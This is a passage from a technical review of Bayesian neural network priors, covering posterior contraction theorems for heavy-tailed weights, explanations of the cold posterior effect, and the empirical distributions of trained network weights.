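$$\frac Kn+\sum_{k>K}k^{-2\beta-1}\approx\frac Kn+\frac{K^{-2\beta}}{2\beta}.$$

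The two terms balance at $K=n^{1/(2\beta+1)}$, and the error is then of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. For a million observations, the best cutoff is about 100 when $\beta=1$ and about 16 when $\beta=2$. The table gives the error calculated from the formula for each combination.

| True smoothness | Keep 16 coefficients | Keep 100 coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.044 | 0.012 |
| β = 2 | 0.0045 | 0.010 |

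The wrong cutoff multiplies the error by 3.6 in one case and 2.2 in the other, and the gap widens as $n$ grows. An adaptive method gets close to the right rate for every $\beta$ without being given $\beta$. Bayesian methods usually adapt by putting another prior on the cutoff or the smoothness, so the sampler has to explore that parameter too.

### Heavy tails instead of a smoothness parameter

Agapiou and Castillo (2023), in *Heavy-tailed Bayesian nonparametric adaptation*, avoid the extra prior by drawing each coefficient as $\sigma_k\zeta_k$, where the scales $\sigma_k$ are fixed in advance and the $\zeta_k$ are independent and heavy-tailed.

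They started from a known result for priors with scales $\sigma_k=k^{-1/2-a}$, whose typical draws have smoothness $a$, and tails like $\exp(-|x|^p/p)$. If the prior is at least as smooth as the truth, so that $a\ge\beta$, the rate is

$$n^{-\beta/(1+2\beta+p(a-\beta))}.$$

With $a=2$ and $\beta=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/5}$ for a Gaussian ($p=2$) and $n^{-1/4}$ for a Laplace ($p=1$). Letting $p$ go to zero would give $n^{-1/3}$, the minimax rate. The formula had not been proved for $p<1$, so this limit was only a guess, but Agapiou and Castillo proved that priors with power-law tails reach the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors.

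Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2025), in *Heavy-tailed and Horseshoe priors for regression and sparse Besov rates*, proved that when a heavy-tailed prior is rougher than the truth, the posterior converges slower than the minimax rate by a power of $n$. The solution is to choose scales that shrink faster than any power of $k$, such as $\sigma_k=e^{-(\log k)^2}$. This prior is too smooth for every $\beta$, but its heavy tails compensate for the excess smoothness. The original theorem required a finite variance, and the 2025 paper extended it to Cauchy and horseshoe priors.

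A Gaussian scale mixture isn't automatically adaptive. The Laplace is one too, and it does not adapt.

### The price of a large weight

The table gives the MAP estimate of a single weight when the prior scale is tiny, to suppress noise, but the measured value is 1. The measurement noise has standard deviation 0.01, as if from averaging 10,000 unit-noise observations.

| Prior scale | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, ν = 3 |
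|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.90 | 0.9996 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.9996 |

The log-likelihood is 5,000 higher at a weight of 1 than at a weight of 0. At the larger scale, the log prior density is lower at 1 than at 0 by 500,000 under the Gaussian, 1,000 under the Laplace and only 25 under the Student-t. Making the scale ten times smaller multiplies the Gaussian penalty by 100 and the Laplace penalty by 10, but adds only about 9 to the Student-t penalty. Because the Student-t penalty grows logarithmically as the scale shrinks, the scale can be very small without ruling out real signals. The Laplace has to compromise between a small scale and keeping real signals, which also causes the Bayesian lasso's slow contraction.

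The Student-t prior still suppresses noise. At a scale of 0.001, the posterior puts more probability near zero than near the measurement unless the measurement exceeds about 4.7 noise standard deviations. Agapiou and Castillo's plots for $\nu=3$ show the same thresholding. With noise of about 0.0003, the posterior mean recovered measurements above 0.002 well at every scale they tried.

### The theorem for deep networks

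In Castillo and Egels (2024), *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, the same idea gives a theorem for fully connected ReLU networks in regression with Gaussian noise. It requires the following:

- Every weight is $\sigma\zeta$, where $\zeta$ has a bounded, symmetric density that decreases away from zero. The log density may fall only about as fast as a power of $\log x$, and $P(\zeta>x)$ must be at most a constant over $x$. The Cauchy and most Student-t distributions qualify, but the Laplace doesn't, because its log density falls linearly.
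- The scale is $\sigma=\exp(-(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)})$ for some $\delta>0$.
- The network has about $(\log n)^{1+\delta}$ hidden layers with $\sqrt n$ units each. For 10,000 observations, this is at least ten layers of 100 units, or roughly 100,000 weights.

The conclusion concerns the fractional posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$ below 1:

$$p_\eta(w\mid\mathcal D)\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)^\eta\,p(w).$$

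With heavy-tailed weights, the posterior contracts at the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the true function $f_0$ is a composition of simpler functions. To get this rate in mean squared error, the network's output must also be cut off at a known bound on $f_0$.

Suppose a function of eight inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then combines the last two, with smoothness 1 at every stage. Ignoring logarithms, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$, because no stage has more than two inputs. For an arbitrary function of eight inputs with smoothness 1, the rate is $n^{-1/10}$. With a million observations, the two rates are about 0.03 and 0.25. The prior does not depend on the structure or the smoothness. Castillo and Egels prove similar results for networks with $n$ units per layer when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional set, and when the function is smoother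 in some directions than in others.

The proof uses the fact that a fractional posterior contracts at rate $\varepsilon_n$ if the prior gives functions within $\varepsilon_n$ of $f_0$ a probability of at least $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$. Some network with $s$ nonzero weights approximates $f_0$ to within $\varepsilon_n$, and none of its weights exceeds a fixed power of $n$. Under a power-law prior, each nonzero weight adds about $\log(1/\sigma)=(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}$ to the negative logarithm of the prior probability. Since $s$ is at most of order $n\varepsilon_n^2/(\log n)^{2(1+\delta)}$, the nonzero weights together add at most order $n\varepsilon_n^2$, as the condition requires.

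All the other weights have to be close to zero. Their errors grow by a factor of up to $\exp(C(\log n)^{2+\delta})$ as they pass through the layers. The scale $\sigma$ has an odd form because it is chosen to shrink faster than this factor grows.

The variational version replaces the fractional posterior with the closest distribution in which the weights are independent and each has a shifted and rescaled copy of the heavy-tailed prior density. It achieves the same rate if the prior has a finite variance. The theorem doesn't apply to standard mean-field variational inference, which uses a Gaussian for each weight. It also covers only the best distribution in the family, which an optimiser may not find.

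### Between the Laplace and power laws

In *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, Agapiou and colleagues extend the rate formula above to every $p>0$ for fractional posteriors, which covers priors with tails between the Laplace and power laws. For $p\le1$ they also prove a matching lower bound that applies to the ordinary posterior, so a Laplace prior that is too smooth is slower than the minimax rate by a power of $n$. The rate improves steadily as $p$ falls, and full adaptation requires $p$ to shrink as the sample grows.

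Their network theorem uses one hidden layer of about $n$ ReLU units, a scale $\sigma=n^{-t}$ with $t>2.5$, and $p=2/\log n$, which is 0.29 for a thousand observations. The fractional posterior then adapts to any smoothness up to 2. The price of a weight of size 1 is

$$\frac{(1/\sigma)^p}{p}=\frac{e^{2t}}{2}\log n,$$

so it is logarithmic in $n$ again, though the constant is above 74. The hidden units' positions are fixed on a grid and only the output weights and a bias are random, so the model is much simpler than an ordinary trained network.

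Agapiou and colleagues also simulated both models. The table gives the average error of the posterior mean over 100 datasets, for a true function with $\beta=1$ and a root-mean-square size of about 1.4. The network's scale doesn't depend on the true smoothness.

| Tail exponent p | Series, n = 400 | Series, n = 4,000 | Network, n = 400 | Network, n = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 0.119 | 0.074 | 0.857 | 0.902 |
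| 1 (Laplace) | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| 1/2 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| 1/4 | 0.092 | 0.040 | 0.068 | 0.050 |
| Shrinking p | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.068 | 0.027 |

The Gaussian prior does so badly in the network results because its scale is tiny, about 0.006 at $n=400$ and a tenth of that at $n=4{,}000$. With a scale chosen using the true smoothness, its error fell to 0.290 and 0.211, still well above the 0.066 and 0.041 for $p=1/4$. In the series model, where all the priors are reasonable, the Laplace prior already performs similarly to the heavier-tailed ones.

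### Adaptation without heavy tails

Heavy-tailed priors are one of several ways to achieve adaptation. Kong and Kim, in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors* (2024), proved near-optimal rates for the ordinary posterior under a broad class of weight priors that includes the Gaussian, but they need a prior on the network's width to achieve adaptation. Castillo and Egels avoid this by fixing a width that is larger than necessary.

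In their theorem the prior still depends on the sample size $n$ through $\sigma$, the width and the depth. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026) removed this dependence in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, for networks with one hidden layer and functions of smoothness at most 1. They draw the width $k$ at random, for instance with probability $2^{-k}$, and then draw the weights. With standard Student-t weights, the posterior contracts at a near-minimax rate for any $\nu$, with no rescaling. Gaussian weights also achieve this if the variance of the output weights grows like $k^{3/d}$.

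The difference again comes from how strongly each prior penalizes large weights. With one input and 100 units, the proof allows for output weights as large as 5,000. The log density at such a weight is 12.5 million lower than at zero under a Gaussian with variance 1, and about 17 lower under a Cauchy. So a Gaussian prior can adapt if its variance is set correctly for each width, and a Student-t prior can adapt without that calculation.

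### Ordinary and fractional posteriors

The results for heavy-tailed priors cover different posteriors. In the table, series priors are priors on wave coefficients, and simplified regression means one noisy measurement of each coefficient.

| Source | Prior and model | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Agapiou and Castillo | Student-t series, simplified regression | Ordinary and fractional |
| Agapiou and Castillo | Student-t series, density estimation and classification | Fractional |
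| Agapiou and colleagues, 2025 | Cauchy and horseshoe series, simplified regression | Ordinary |
| Castillo and Egels | Deep ReLU networks, regression | Fractional, or ordinary with a special prior on the noise |
| Agapiou and colleagues, 2026 | ReLU networks with one hidden layer, regression | Fractional |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ReLU networks with one hidden layer and random width, regression | Fractional |

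The reason is technical. The standard proof for an ordinary posterior also needs a manageable set of functions outside which the prior probability is below about $e^{-Cn\varepsilon_n^2}$. In the one-input example with a million observations and $\beta=1$, $n\varepsilon_n^2$ is 100. A Gaussian variable exceeds about 14 in absolute value with probability $e^{-100}$, but a Cauchy variable exceeds about $10^{43}$ with the same probability, and a set that allows weights that large is too big for the proof to work.

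Castillo and Egels get round this by giving the noise variance $\tau^2$ a prior proportional to $(\tau^2)^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-b\tau^2}$, with $0<b<1$. Let $S$ be the sum of squared residuals. Multiplying by the likelihood and substituting $\tau^2=v/b$ gives

$$(\tau^2)^{-n/2}e^{-S/(2\tau^2)}\cdot(\tau^2)^{(1-b)n/2}e^{-b\tau^2}\;\propto\;\Big[v^{-n/2}e^{-S/(2v)}\Big]^{b}e^{-v}.$$

The right side is a fractional likelihood with power $b$, noise variance $v$ and an exponential prior on $v$. For the function, this ordinary posterior is therefore equivalent to a fractional posterior, and it overestimates the noise variance by a factor of about $1/b$.

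Agapiou and Castillo conjecture that the fractional results also hold for the ordinary posterior. In their simulations, powers of 0.9 and 1 gave almost the same results.

In regression with known noise variance, a fractional posterior equals an ordinary posterior that assumes a variance $1/\eta$ times as large. At $\eta=0.5$, intervals for quantities that the data determine well are about 41% wider. Cold posteriors instead give the data more influence, and these theorems don't cover them.

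### Sampling, sample size and calibration

The theorems describe the exact posterior or the exact variational optimum, and a sampler may not reach the exact posterior. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the scale in Castillo and Egels's theorem would be below $e^{-121}$, or about $3\times10^{-53}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number. HMC applied directly to Student-t weights with that scale would need a similarly small step size to stay stable near zero, so a weight would take roughly $10^{52}$ steps to reach 1.

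Better parametrisations avoid that problem. Agapiou and colleagues sampled their networks by writing each weight as a function of a standard Gaussian variable, but heavier tails still required smaller steps and more iterations. They limited computation for the widest network by keeping $p$ from getting too small. Castillo and Egels ran no simulations, and expect MCMC to become intractable for very large networks. They also suggest varying the scales across the network, with some close to 1, which may work better on small samples.

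The tiny scale also penalizes large weights heavily. Under a Cauchy prior with scale $e^{-121}$, each weight above 1 lowers the log probability by about 121. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten digits has a total loss of about 138,000 on MNIST, so even a perfect fit could offset the penalty for little more than a thousand such weights. The theorem doesn't describe the priors that practitioners use, which have far larger scales.

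Logarithmic factors also matter at realistic sample sizes. With Student-t weights, Castillo and Egels's rate replaces $n$ by $n/(\log n)^{3+2\delta}$, which is less than 380 for a million observations. For one input and $\beta=1$, ignoring constants, the bound is about 0.14, compared with 0.01 without the logarithmic factor. They didn't try to minimize these factors, so the true error may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

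A posterior can contract at the minimax rate and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a distribution that put all its probability on one good estimate would contract at that rate, but its intervals would have zero width. In one of Agapiou and Castillo's simulations, where the true smoothness was about 1, a Student-t prior with $a=5$ gave an overconfident posterior at all but the lowest noise levels, because almost every coefficient with a weak signal stayed near zero with very little variance. The prior with faster-shrinking scales did better because its scales are larger at the frequencies that matter in a finite sample.

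Agapiou and Castillo prove one result about uncertainty. In simplified regression, the ordinary posterior's credible bands for the running integral of $f_0$ have the correct coverage as $n$ grows. The result covers only that integral, and nobody has proved a counterpart for the predictions of a neural network with heavy-tailed weights.

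## Why did researchers doubt the Gaussian prior?

Two observations led researchers to doubt the Gaussian prior. Bayesian neural networks that used it often predicted worse than ordinary networks unless someone artificially sharpened the posterior, and the weights of some ordinary networks had heavier tails than a Gaussian. A bad prior is only one of several competing explanations for the first observation. The second is a more direct hint, though a prior doesn't have to resemble trained weights.

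### The cold posterior effect

To sharpen a posterior, one raises it to the power $1/T$, where the temperature $T$ is below 1:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal D)^{1/T}\propto p(\mathcal D\mid w)^{1/T}\,p(w)^{1/T}.$$

At temperature $T=0.1$, every training example counts ten times. As $T$ goes to zero, all the probability moves to the MAP estimates. The cold posterior effect occurs when predictions are better at some $T<1$ than at $T=1$.

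Cooling also changes the prior. A Gaussian stays Gaussian with variance $T\sigma^2$, and a Laplace stays Laplace with scale $Tb$. A Student-t becomes a Student-t with $(\nu+1)/T-1$ degrees of freedom, so its tail gets lighter as $T$ falls. The priors in the table have unit variance before cooling, with $\nu=3$ for the Student-t.

| Temperature | Gaussian, standard deviation | Laplace, standard deviation | Student-t, standard deviation | Student-t, degrees of freedom |
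|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 39 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 399 |

At low temperatures, a comparison between these priors is therefore mostly a comparison of widths, and the Student-t is practically a Gaussian.

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) made the effect a research problem in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* They gave a standard Gaussian prior to ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network trained on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10, and to a text model trained on 20,000 film reviews from IMDB. For ResNet-20 they ran SG-MCMC for 1,500 epochs and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks. The baseline was a single network trained for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which reached 92.2% accuracy.

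At $T=1$ the averaged networks performed worse than the single network. Below $T=0.1$ their accuracy and NLL improved markedly, and they still beat the single network at $T=10^{-4}$. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. Calibration improved as well. Earlier papers had used cooling without drawing much attention to it, and one had done so because of an implementation mistake. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian deep network that performed well at $T=1$.

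### Why T = 1 should be best

Suppose that nature draws the weights from the prior and then the labels from the likelihood. Let $p$ be the Bayesian prediction for a new label $y^*$ and $q$ any other prediction made from the same data. Then

$$E\big[\log p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)-\log q(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal D)\big]=E\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]\ge0.$$

No prediction, including one from a cooled posterior, can have a lower negative log-likelihood than the true posterior's prediction when averaged over datasets that the model itself generates. If cooling consistently helps on real data, then the prior is wrong, the likelihood is wrong, or the sampler isn't producing the true posterior.

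The simplest reason cooling can help is that the model assumes too much noise. In regression, cooling multiplies the assumed noise variance by $T$. If that variance is four times too large, $T=1/4$ corrects it, though cooling also changes the prior. Ben Adlam, Jasper Snoek and Samuel Smith showed in 2020 that cooling can help for this reason in Gaussian process regression, where the posterior is exact, so the effect doesn't require a bad sampler.

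Wenzel and colleagues also found little wrong with their sampler. On data they generated from small networks drawn from the prior, HMC and SG-MCMC agreed closely and $T=1$ was best. On real data, $T<1$ remained best at every batch size they tried. Extrapolating to an infinite number of samples did not close the performance gap between $T=1$ and $T<1$ either.

### Data augmentation

Image classifiers usually train on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. Pavel Izmailov and co-authors, who ran HMC on networks of this size in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), identified this augmentation as the key factor because the cold posterior effect disappeared without it. Fortuin and colleagues saw nearly the same with SG-MCMC, as did Noci, Roth and colleagues in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021). Without augmentation,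 Noci and colleagues found $T=1$ close to optimal on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Sanyam Kapoor and co-authors gave a mechanism in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022). Standard code replaces each image with a random copy at every step, so over time the sampler uses the average log-likelihood over the copies:

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y\mid x_k,w).$$

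Each of the $K$ copies counts as only $1/K$ of an example. If the copies were independent examples, the sum would be correct, and $T=1/K$ would recover it.

But *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the copies aren't independent, because someone labelled the picture once, not once per copy. Continuous rotations also allow infinitely many copies, and counting them all as separate observations would make the prior irrelevant. The averaged expression isn't a proper likelihood either. If a two-class network gives class A a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on another, the averaged logs correspond to 0.67 for A and 0.22 for B, which sum to 0.89 rather than 1.

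Nabarro and colleagues therefore built valid likelihoods by averaging the network's probabilities, or its raw outputs, over the augmented copies. With eight copies per image, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 still predicted better at low temperatures in every variant except one, which performed clearly worse than the rest. They conclude that an invalid likelihood does not explain the effect. They also suggest that the effect's absence without augmentation may be the artefact, since augmentation improves predictions and the better model probably includes it.

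*How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) models the copies as correlated, so together they carry more information than one example but less than $K$ examples. It proves that, under this model, tempering approximates the correct posterior and matches it exactly in simplified settings.

The result on film reviews is harder to explain by data augmentation, because Wenzel and colleagues did not augment the reviews. Kapoor and co-authors reply that the HMC study found no effect on the reviews. If so, that part of the original result may have come from the sampler.

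### Curated labels

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, blamed the likelihood for a different reason. The makers of CIFAR-10 and similar datasets threw out ambiguous pictures. Suppose $S$ people label each picture independently and it enters the dataset only if they all agree. The probability of a picture entering with label $y$ is then

$$p(y\mid x,w)^S,$$

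which is a likelihood at temperature $1/S$. With five labellers, a network that gives the label 99% has a likelihood 2.9 times that of a network that gives it 80%, whereas a standard likelihood makes the ratio 1.24. The correspondence is only approximate, because the full likelihood also includes the rejected pictures, which nobody has kept.

Aitchison tested the theory in three ways:

- He used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with about 50 human labels per image, and trained on those 10,000 images. With one label each, cooling helped a great deal. With all the labels, it helped far less.
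- From a collection of galaxy images with about 50 volunteer labels each, he took a random subset and a subset with the highest agreement. Cooling improved the test error and log-likelihood by a factor of about three on the high-agreement galaxies, and by only about 20% on the random ones.
- He added random errors to the CIFAR-10 labels. The benefit of cooling shrank and eventually reversed.

The results fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the networks' likelihood allows for more label noise than the data contain. Fifty labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, as Aitchison acknowledges, so they would help whenever the likelihood is too weak. High-agreement galaxies have cleaner labels however they were selected.

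Noci and colleagues found mixed evidence that data curation causes the cold posterior effect. CIFAR-10 and SVHN are both curated, but neither showed the effect without data augmentation. When they simulated curation, using trained networks as the labellers, the effect appeared only if they curated the test set as well as the training set. Curation can therefore cause the effect, but it probably isn't the main cause on the standard image benchmarks.

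### A prior that rewards confidence

In regression, one can correct a wrong noise level by changing the noise variance. The standard likelihood for classification has no such parameter, so Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, expressed the noise level through the prior instead. They first showed that a Gaussian weight prior can't do this. Widening the prior made networks drawn from it much more confident, but at $T=1$ the trained posterior had low confidence at every prior width.

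Their DirClip prior acts on the predicted probabilities $\hat y_k$ for each training image:

$$\log p=(\alpha-1)\sum_k\max(\log\hat y_k,\,v)+\text{const}.$$

With $\alpha<1$, it rewards small probabilities, which usually means that the network commits to one class. Without the cutoff $v$, for example $-10$, the reward would be unbounded and there would be no proper posterior. On augmented CIFAR-10 at $T=1$, lowering $\alpha$ raised ResNet-20's training accuracy from 88% to 99% and its test accuracy from 89% to almost 94%, nearly as high as with cooling. Below $\alpha=0.8$, training from random weights collapsed to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, so those runs started from a network that already fitted the training data.

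They also proposed a prior proportional to $(\max_k\hat y_k)^{1/T-1}$. Multiplied by the standard likelihood, it equals the cooled likelihood whenever the network's top class is correct. When the top class is wrong, the two differ greatly. For example, if a network at $T=0.1$ assigns 1% probability to the correct class and 99% to a wrong one, the cooled likelihood is $10^{-20}$, but the product is 0.009. With two classes at this temperature, the product also has a local maximum where the correct class has a probability of 10%, so gradient-based samplers get stuck there.

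So a prior can replace cooling, but both of these differ from the weight priors in the earlier sections. A weight prior enters only once, while each of these contributes one factor per training image and so grows with the dataset as a likelihood does. The result supports the view that the standard model assumes too much label noise, but it gives no reason to expect heavier tails on the weights to help.

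### Evidence against the prior itself

Wenzel and colleagues found some direct evidence against the Gaussian prior. When they drew ResNet-20 weights from the standard Gaussian prior, each sampled network assigned most of the probability to the same few classes for every training image, which is unlikely behavior for a sensible classifier. In fully connected networks, the effect grew with depth and width. Changing the prior's variance did not remove it.

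Noci and colleagues designed a cleaner test by varying the size of the dataset. A prior matters most when there are few examples, so a bad one should do the most harm on small datasets. In Aitchison's theory, by contrast, the best temperature depends on the number of labellers, so dropping examples at random shouldn't change it. They trained on random subsets of SVHN with 4,096 to 32,768 images, without augmentation and with the same number of gradient steps. The cold posterior effect appeared and was stronger for smaller subsets. It also appeared with full-batch sampling on a toy two-class problem whose optimal decision boundary is a straight line. There the cooled posterior produced simpler decision boundaries than the true posterior did.

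The subset experiment is probably the best evidence that the Gaussian prior hurts, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the prior. The problem could be its scale, the lack of correlation between weights, or its thin tails.

### What later work has settled

In 2021, Noci and colleagues showed that simulated curation, data augmentation and small samples could each produce the cold posterior effect on its own. They expected no single cause and no simple fix. Later work identified the approximation to the posterior as another cause.

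In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that mean-field variational inference in Bayesian linear regression makes predictions too uncertain on average for inputs like the training data. This happens even though the method is known for underestimating the uncertainty of the weights.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, each with prior variance 1, and two inputs that always equal 1. There are 100 observations with noise variance 1. The data provide information only about $w_1+w_2$, and the prediction depends only on that sum.

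| Quantity | Exact posterior variance | Mean-field variance | Mean-field variance at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1+w_2$ | 0.0100 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |
| $w_1-w_2$ | 2 | 0.0198 | 0.0099 |

The mean-field method ignores the negative correlation between the two weights, so it overestimates the variance of their sum by a factor of two. With ten equal inputs, the factor would be almost ten. Cooling to $T=0.5$ corrects the two-weight case without changing the likelihood or prior, but it makes the error in $w_1-w_2$ slightly worse.

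Cheng and colleagues found in November 2026 that the effect's strength depends heavily on the approximation. With augmentation off, they lowered the temperature from 1 to $10^{-7}$ on three image datasets. The effect was pronounced for mean-field methods and varied for the Laplace approximation. Ensembles whose members repel each other in weight space were fairly stable across temperatures.

Cooling also helps outside classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) applied Bayesian networks to Q-learning, in which an agent learns the value of its actions by trial and error. Colder posteriors performed better on a set of small video games, with 50 runs per temperature. Q-learning has no curated labels, so Aitchison's theory can't explain this result.

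The cold posterior effect is therefore a weaker reason to abandon the Gaussian prior than it seemed in 2020. On image benchmarks with a good sampler, most of the effect disappears without data augmentation. The prior remains a plausible cause in fully connected networks and on small datasets, where Fortuin and colleagues removed the effect by using heavy-tailed priors.

### The weights of trained networks

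Fortuin and colleagues took a more direct approach and examined the weights of networks trained with ordinary SGD. They used no weight decay, so that no prior would influence the result. The first two networks were a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, both trained on MNIST. Their weights had clearly heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution described them reasonably well.

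For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they fitted a Student-t distribution to the weights of each layer. The degrees of freedom were small in the early layers, which means heavy tails, and much larger in the later layers, where the weights were close to Gaussian. Neighbouring weights within each convolutional filter were also correlated, more strongly in later layers.

They attribute this to early filters responding to a small patch of the input. Most of a filter's weights lie outside the patch and are close to zero, while a few inside it are large. Deeper filters cover larger areas, so this difference shrinks.

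SGD itself can also produce heavy tails, and Fortuin and colleagues cite a 2020 paper on this by Mert Gürbüzbalaban, Umut Şimşekli and Lingjiong Zhu. Near a minimum of the loss, one SGD step with learning rate $\eta$ on a single weight is roughly

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta h)\,w+\eta g,$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the loss on the current minibatch and $g$ is random noise. Usually $|1-\eta h|<1$ and the weight shrinks. Occasionally a minibatch has such high curvature that the weight grows. Several of these in a row are exponentially rare, but they also make the weight exponentially large, and together these give a power-law tail. Its exponent $\alpha$, which plays the role of $\nu$ in a Student-t, solves

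$$E\,|1-\eta h|^{\alpha}=1.$$

Higher learning rates and smaller batches produce heavier tails. For linear regression with one standard Gaussian input and one example per step, the tail index $\alpha$ falls from 4 at a learning rate of 0.38 to 2 at 0.67, where the variance becomes infinite. With eight examples per step, the variance stays finite up to a learning rate of 1.6.

The theory that SGD noise produces heavy tails describes how one weight varies over a long run of training, whereas Fortuin and colleagues' histograms show many weights at the end of one run. They had also cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its initial value by then, which should have made the tails lighter. So SGD noise may not explain the heavy tails they saw.

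Measurements on large models are less favourable to heavy tails. *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) found that the vast majority of weights look Gaussian, but some matrices, such as an early attention matrix in Qwen2.5, have sharply peaked distributions. It argues that the Gaussian shape is only noise that hides a sparse set of useful weights. In its simulation, adding a little Gaussian noise to a sparse matrix produces a sharp peak, while adding a lot makes the distribution look Gaussian.

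The kurtosis formula for scale mixtures agrees with the simulation. Suppose a tenth of the weights are useful, with standard deviation 0.1, the rest are zero, and noise is added to all of them. Noise with standard deviation 0.03 gives a kurtosis of about 10.5, while noise with standard deviation 0.2 gives 3.02, close to the Gaussian value of 3. The simulation shows that the explanation is possible, but many other processes would also give a Gaussian histogram.

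*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) identified the Transformer weight matrices for which a power law fits significantly better than an exponential. For one of them, an attention matrix in the encoder's first layer, this held throughout training.

Other research studies the spectrum of a weight matrix, meaning the distribution of its eigenvalues or singular values. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (2026) reports that training often makes spectra heavy-tailed and that their shape strongly predicts model quality. This is not evidence for heavy-tailed priors on single weights. A large matrix of independent Laplace weights has practically the same spectrum as a Gaussian one of equal variance, and a matrix with heavy-tailed singular values and randomly oriented singular vectors has nearly Gaussian entries. A heavy-tailed spectrum suggests that the weights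 depend on one another, which an independent prior of any shape leaves out.

### From trained weights to a prior

Fortuin and colleagues justify copying trained weights into the prior as an informal version of expectation maximisation. That algorithm alternates between computing the posterior under the current prior and choosing the prior parameters $\theta$ that best fit it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_\theta\;E_{p(w\mid\mathcal D,\theta_{\text{old}})}\big[\log p(w\mid\theta)\big].$$

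They replace the posterior with the weights that SGD finds and use only the general shape of the distribution, which limits the risk of overfitting. The argument is intuitive, because SGD solutions work well and a good prior shouldn't make them nearly impossible. But a single SGD solution is a poor substitute for the posterior. For example, if black pixels are encoded as 0, a weight on an always-black pixel gets no gradient, and without weight decay it keeps its random starting value. The histogram then mixes untrained weights with trained ones, and a difference in width between the two groups is enough to produce heavy tails.

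The same problem arises if units differ in scale. Suppose each unit's incoming weights are Gaussian, but the variance differs between units and follows an exponential distribution. The histogram of the whole layer is then exactly Laplace, although no unit has Laplace weights. The appropriate prior would be a Gaussian with one random scale per unit, which behaves very differently from independent Laplace weights.

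The squares of the weights make the two cases easy to tell apart. The squares of two weights in the same unit have a correlation of 0.2 if the weights share an exponentially distributed variance, and zero if they are independent Laplace weights. Fortuin and colleagues looked for correlations between the weights themselves, which are zero in both cases.

Even an accurate description of trained weights may not be a good prior, because some features of those weights are undesirable effects of training. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can always lower its loss by scaling up its output weights, so without weight decay they keep growing. This growth is a form of overconfidence, which a prior should probably discourage. Similarly, if the tails of the weight distribution depend on the learning rate and batch size, they are more a result of the optimiser than of the problem.

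A prior that resembles the trained weights does not always predict better. Convolutional networks trained on MNIST also had weights closer to a Laplace than to a Gaussian distribution, yet the Gaussian prior predicted better in most of Fortuin and colleagues' tests of these networks.

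## Do heavy tails improve accuracy and calibration when the posterior is sampled?

With posterior sampling, heavy-tailed priors improve accuracy and NLL in fully connected image classifiers, but Gaussian priors do as well or better in convolutional networks. On film reviews and small regression datasets, the differences between priors are too small to distinguish from noise. Calibration doesn't improve consistently in any of these settings. The prior's effect is easiest to see with sampling, since Cheng and colleagues found that the choice among simple priors made little or no difference under approximations that need less computation.

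### The main experiment

Fortuin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They trained their three-layer FCNN and a small CNN (two convolutional layers of 64 channels and one fully connected layer) on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For every combination of network, dataset, prior and temperature, they ran five SG-MCMC chains with minibatches of 128 images.

The priors were the Gaussian, the Laplace and the Student-t with $\nu=3$, plus a Gaussian with correlated weights for the convolutional networks. All had the same variance, set by the He rule, a common way to initialise networks that keeps activations about the same size across layers. For ReLU units this variance is $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to a unit. A first-layer unit in the FCNN has 784 inputs, so its weights have a prior standard deviation of about 0.05.

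They measured error and NLL on ordinary test images, calibration on rotated digits, and OOD detection on images from a different dataset. The calibration and OOD results therefore describe behaviour on images unlike the training data, which is a harder test than calibration on the usual test set. The table shows which kind of prior did best.

| Network and data | Error and NLL | Calibration | OOD detection |
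|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN, MNIST | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian | About equal |
| FCNN, FashionMNIST | Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | Gaussian |
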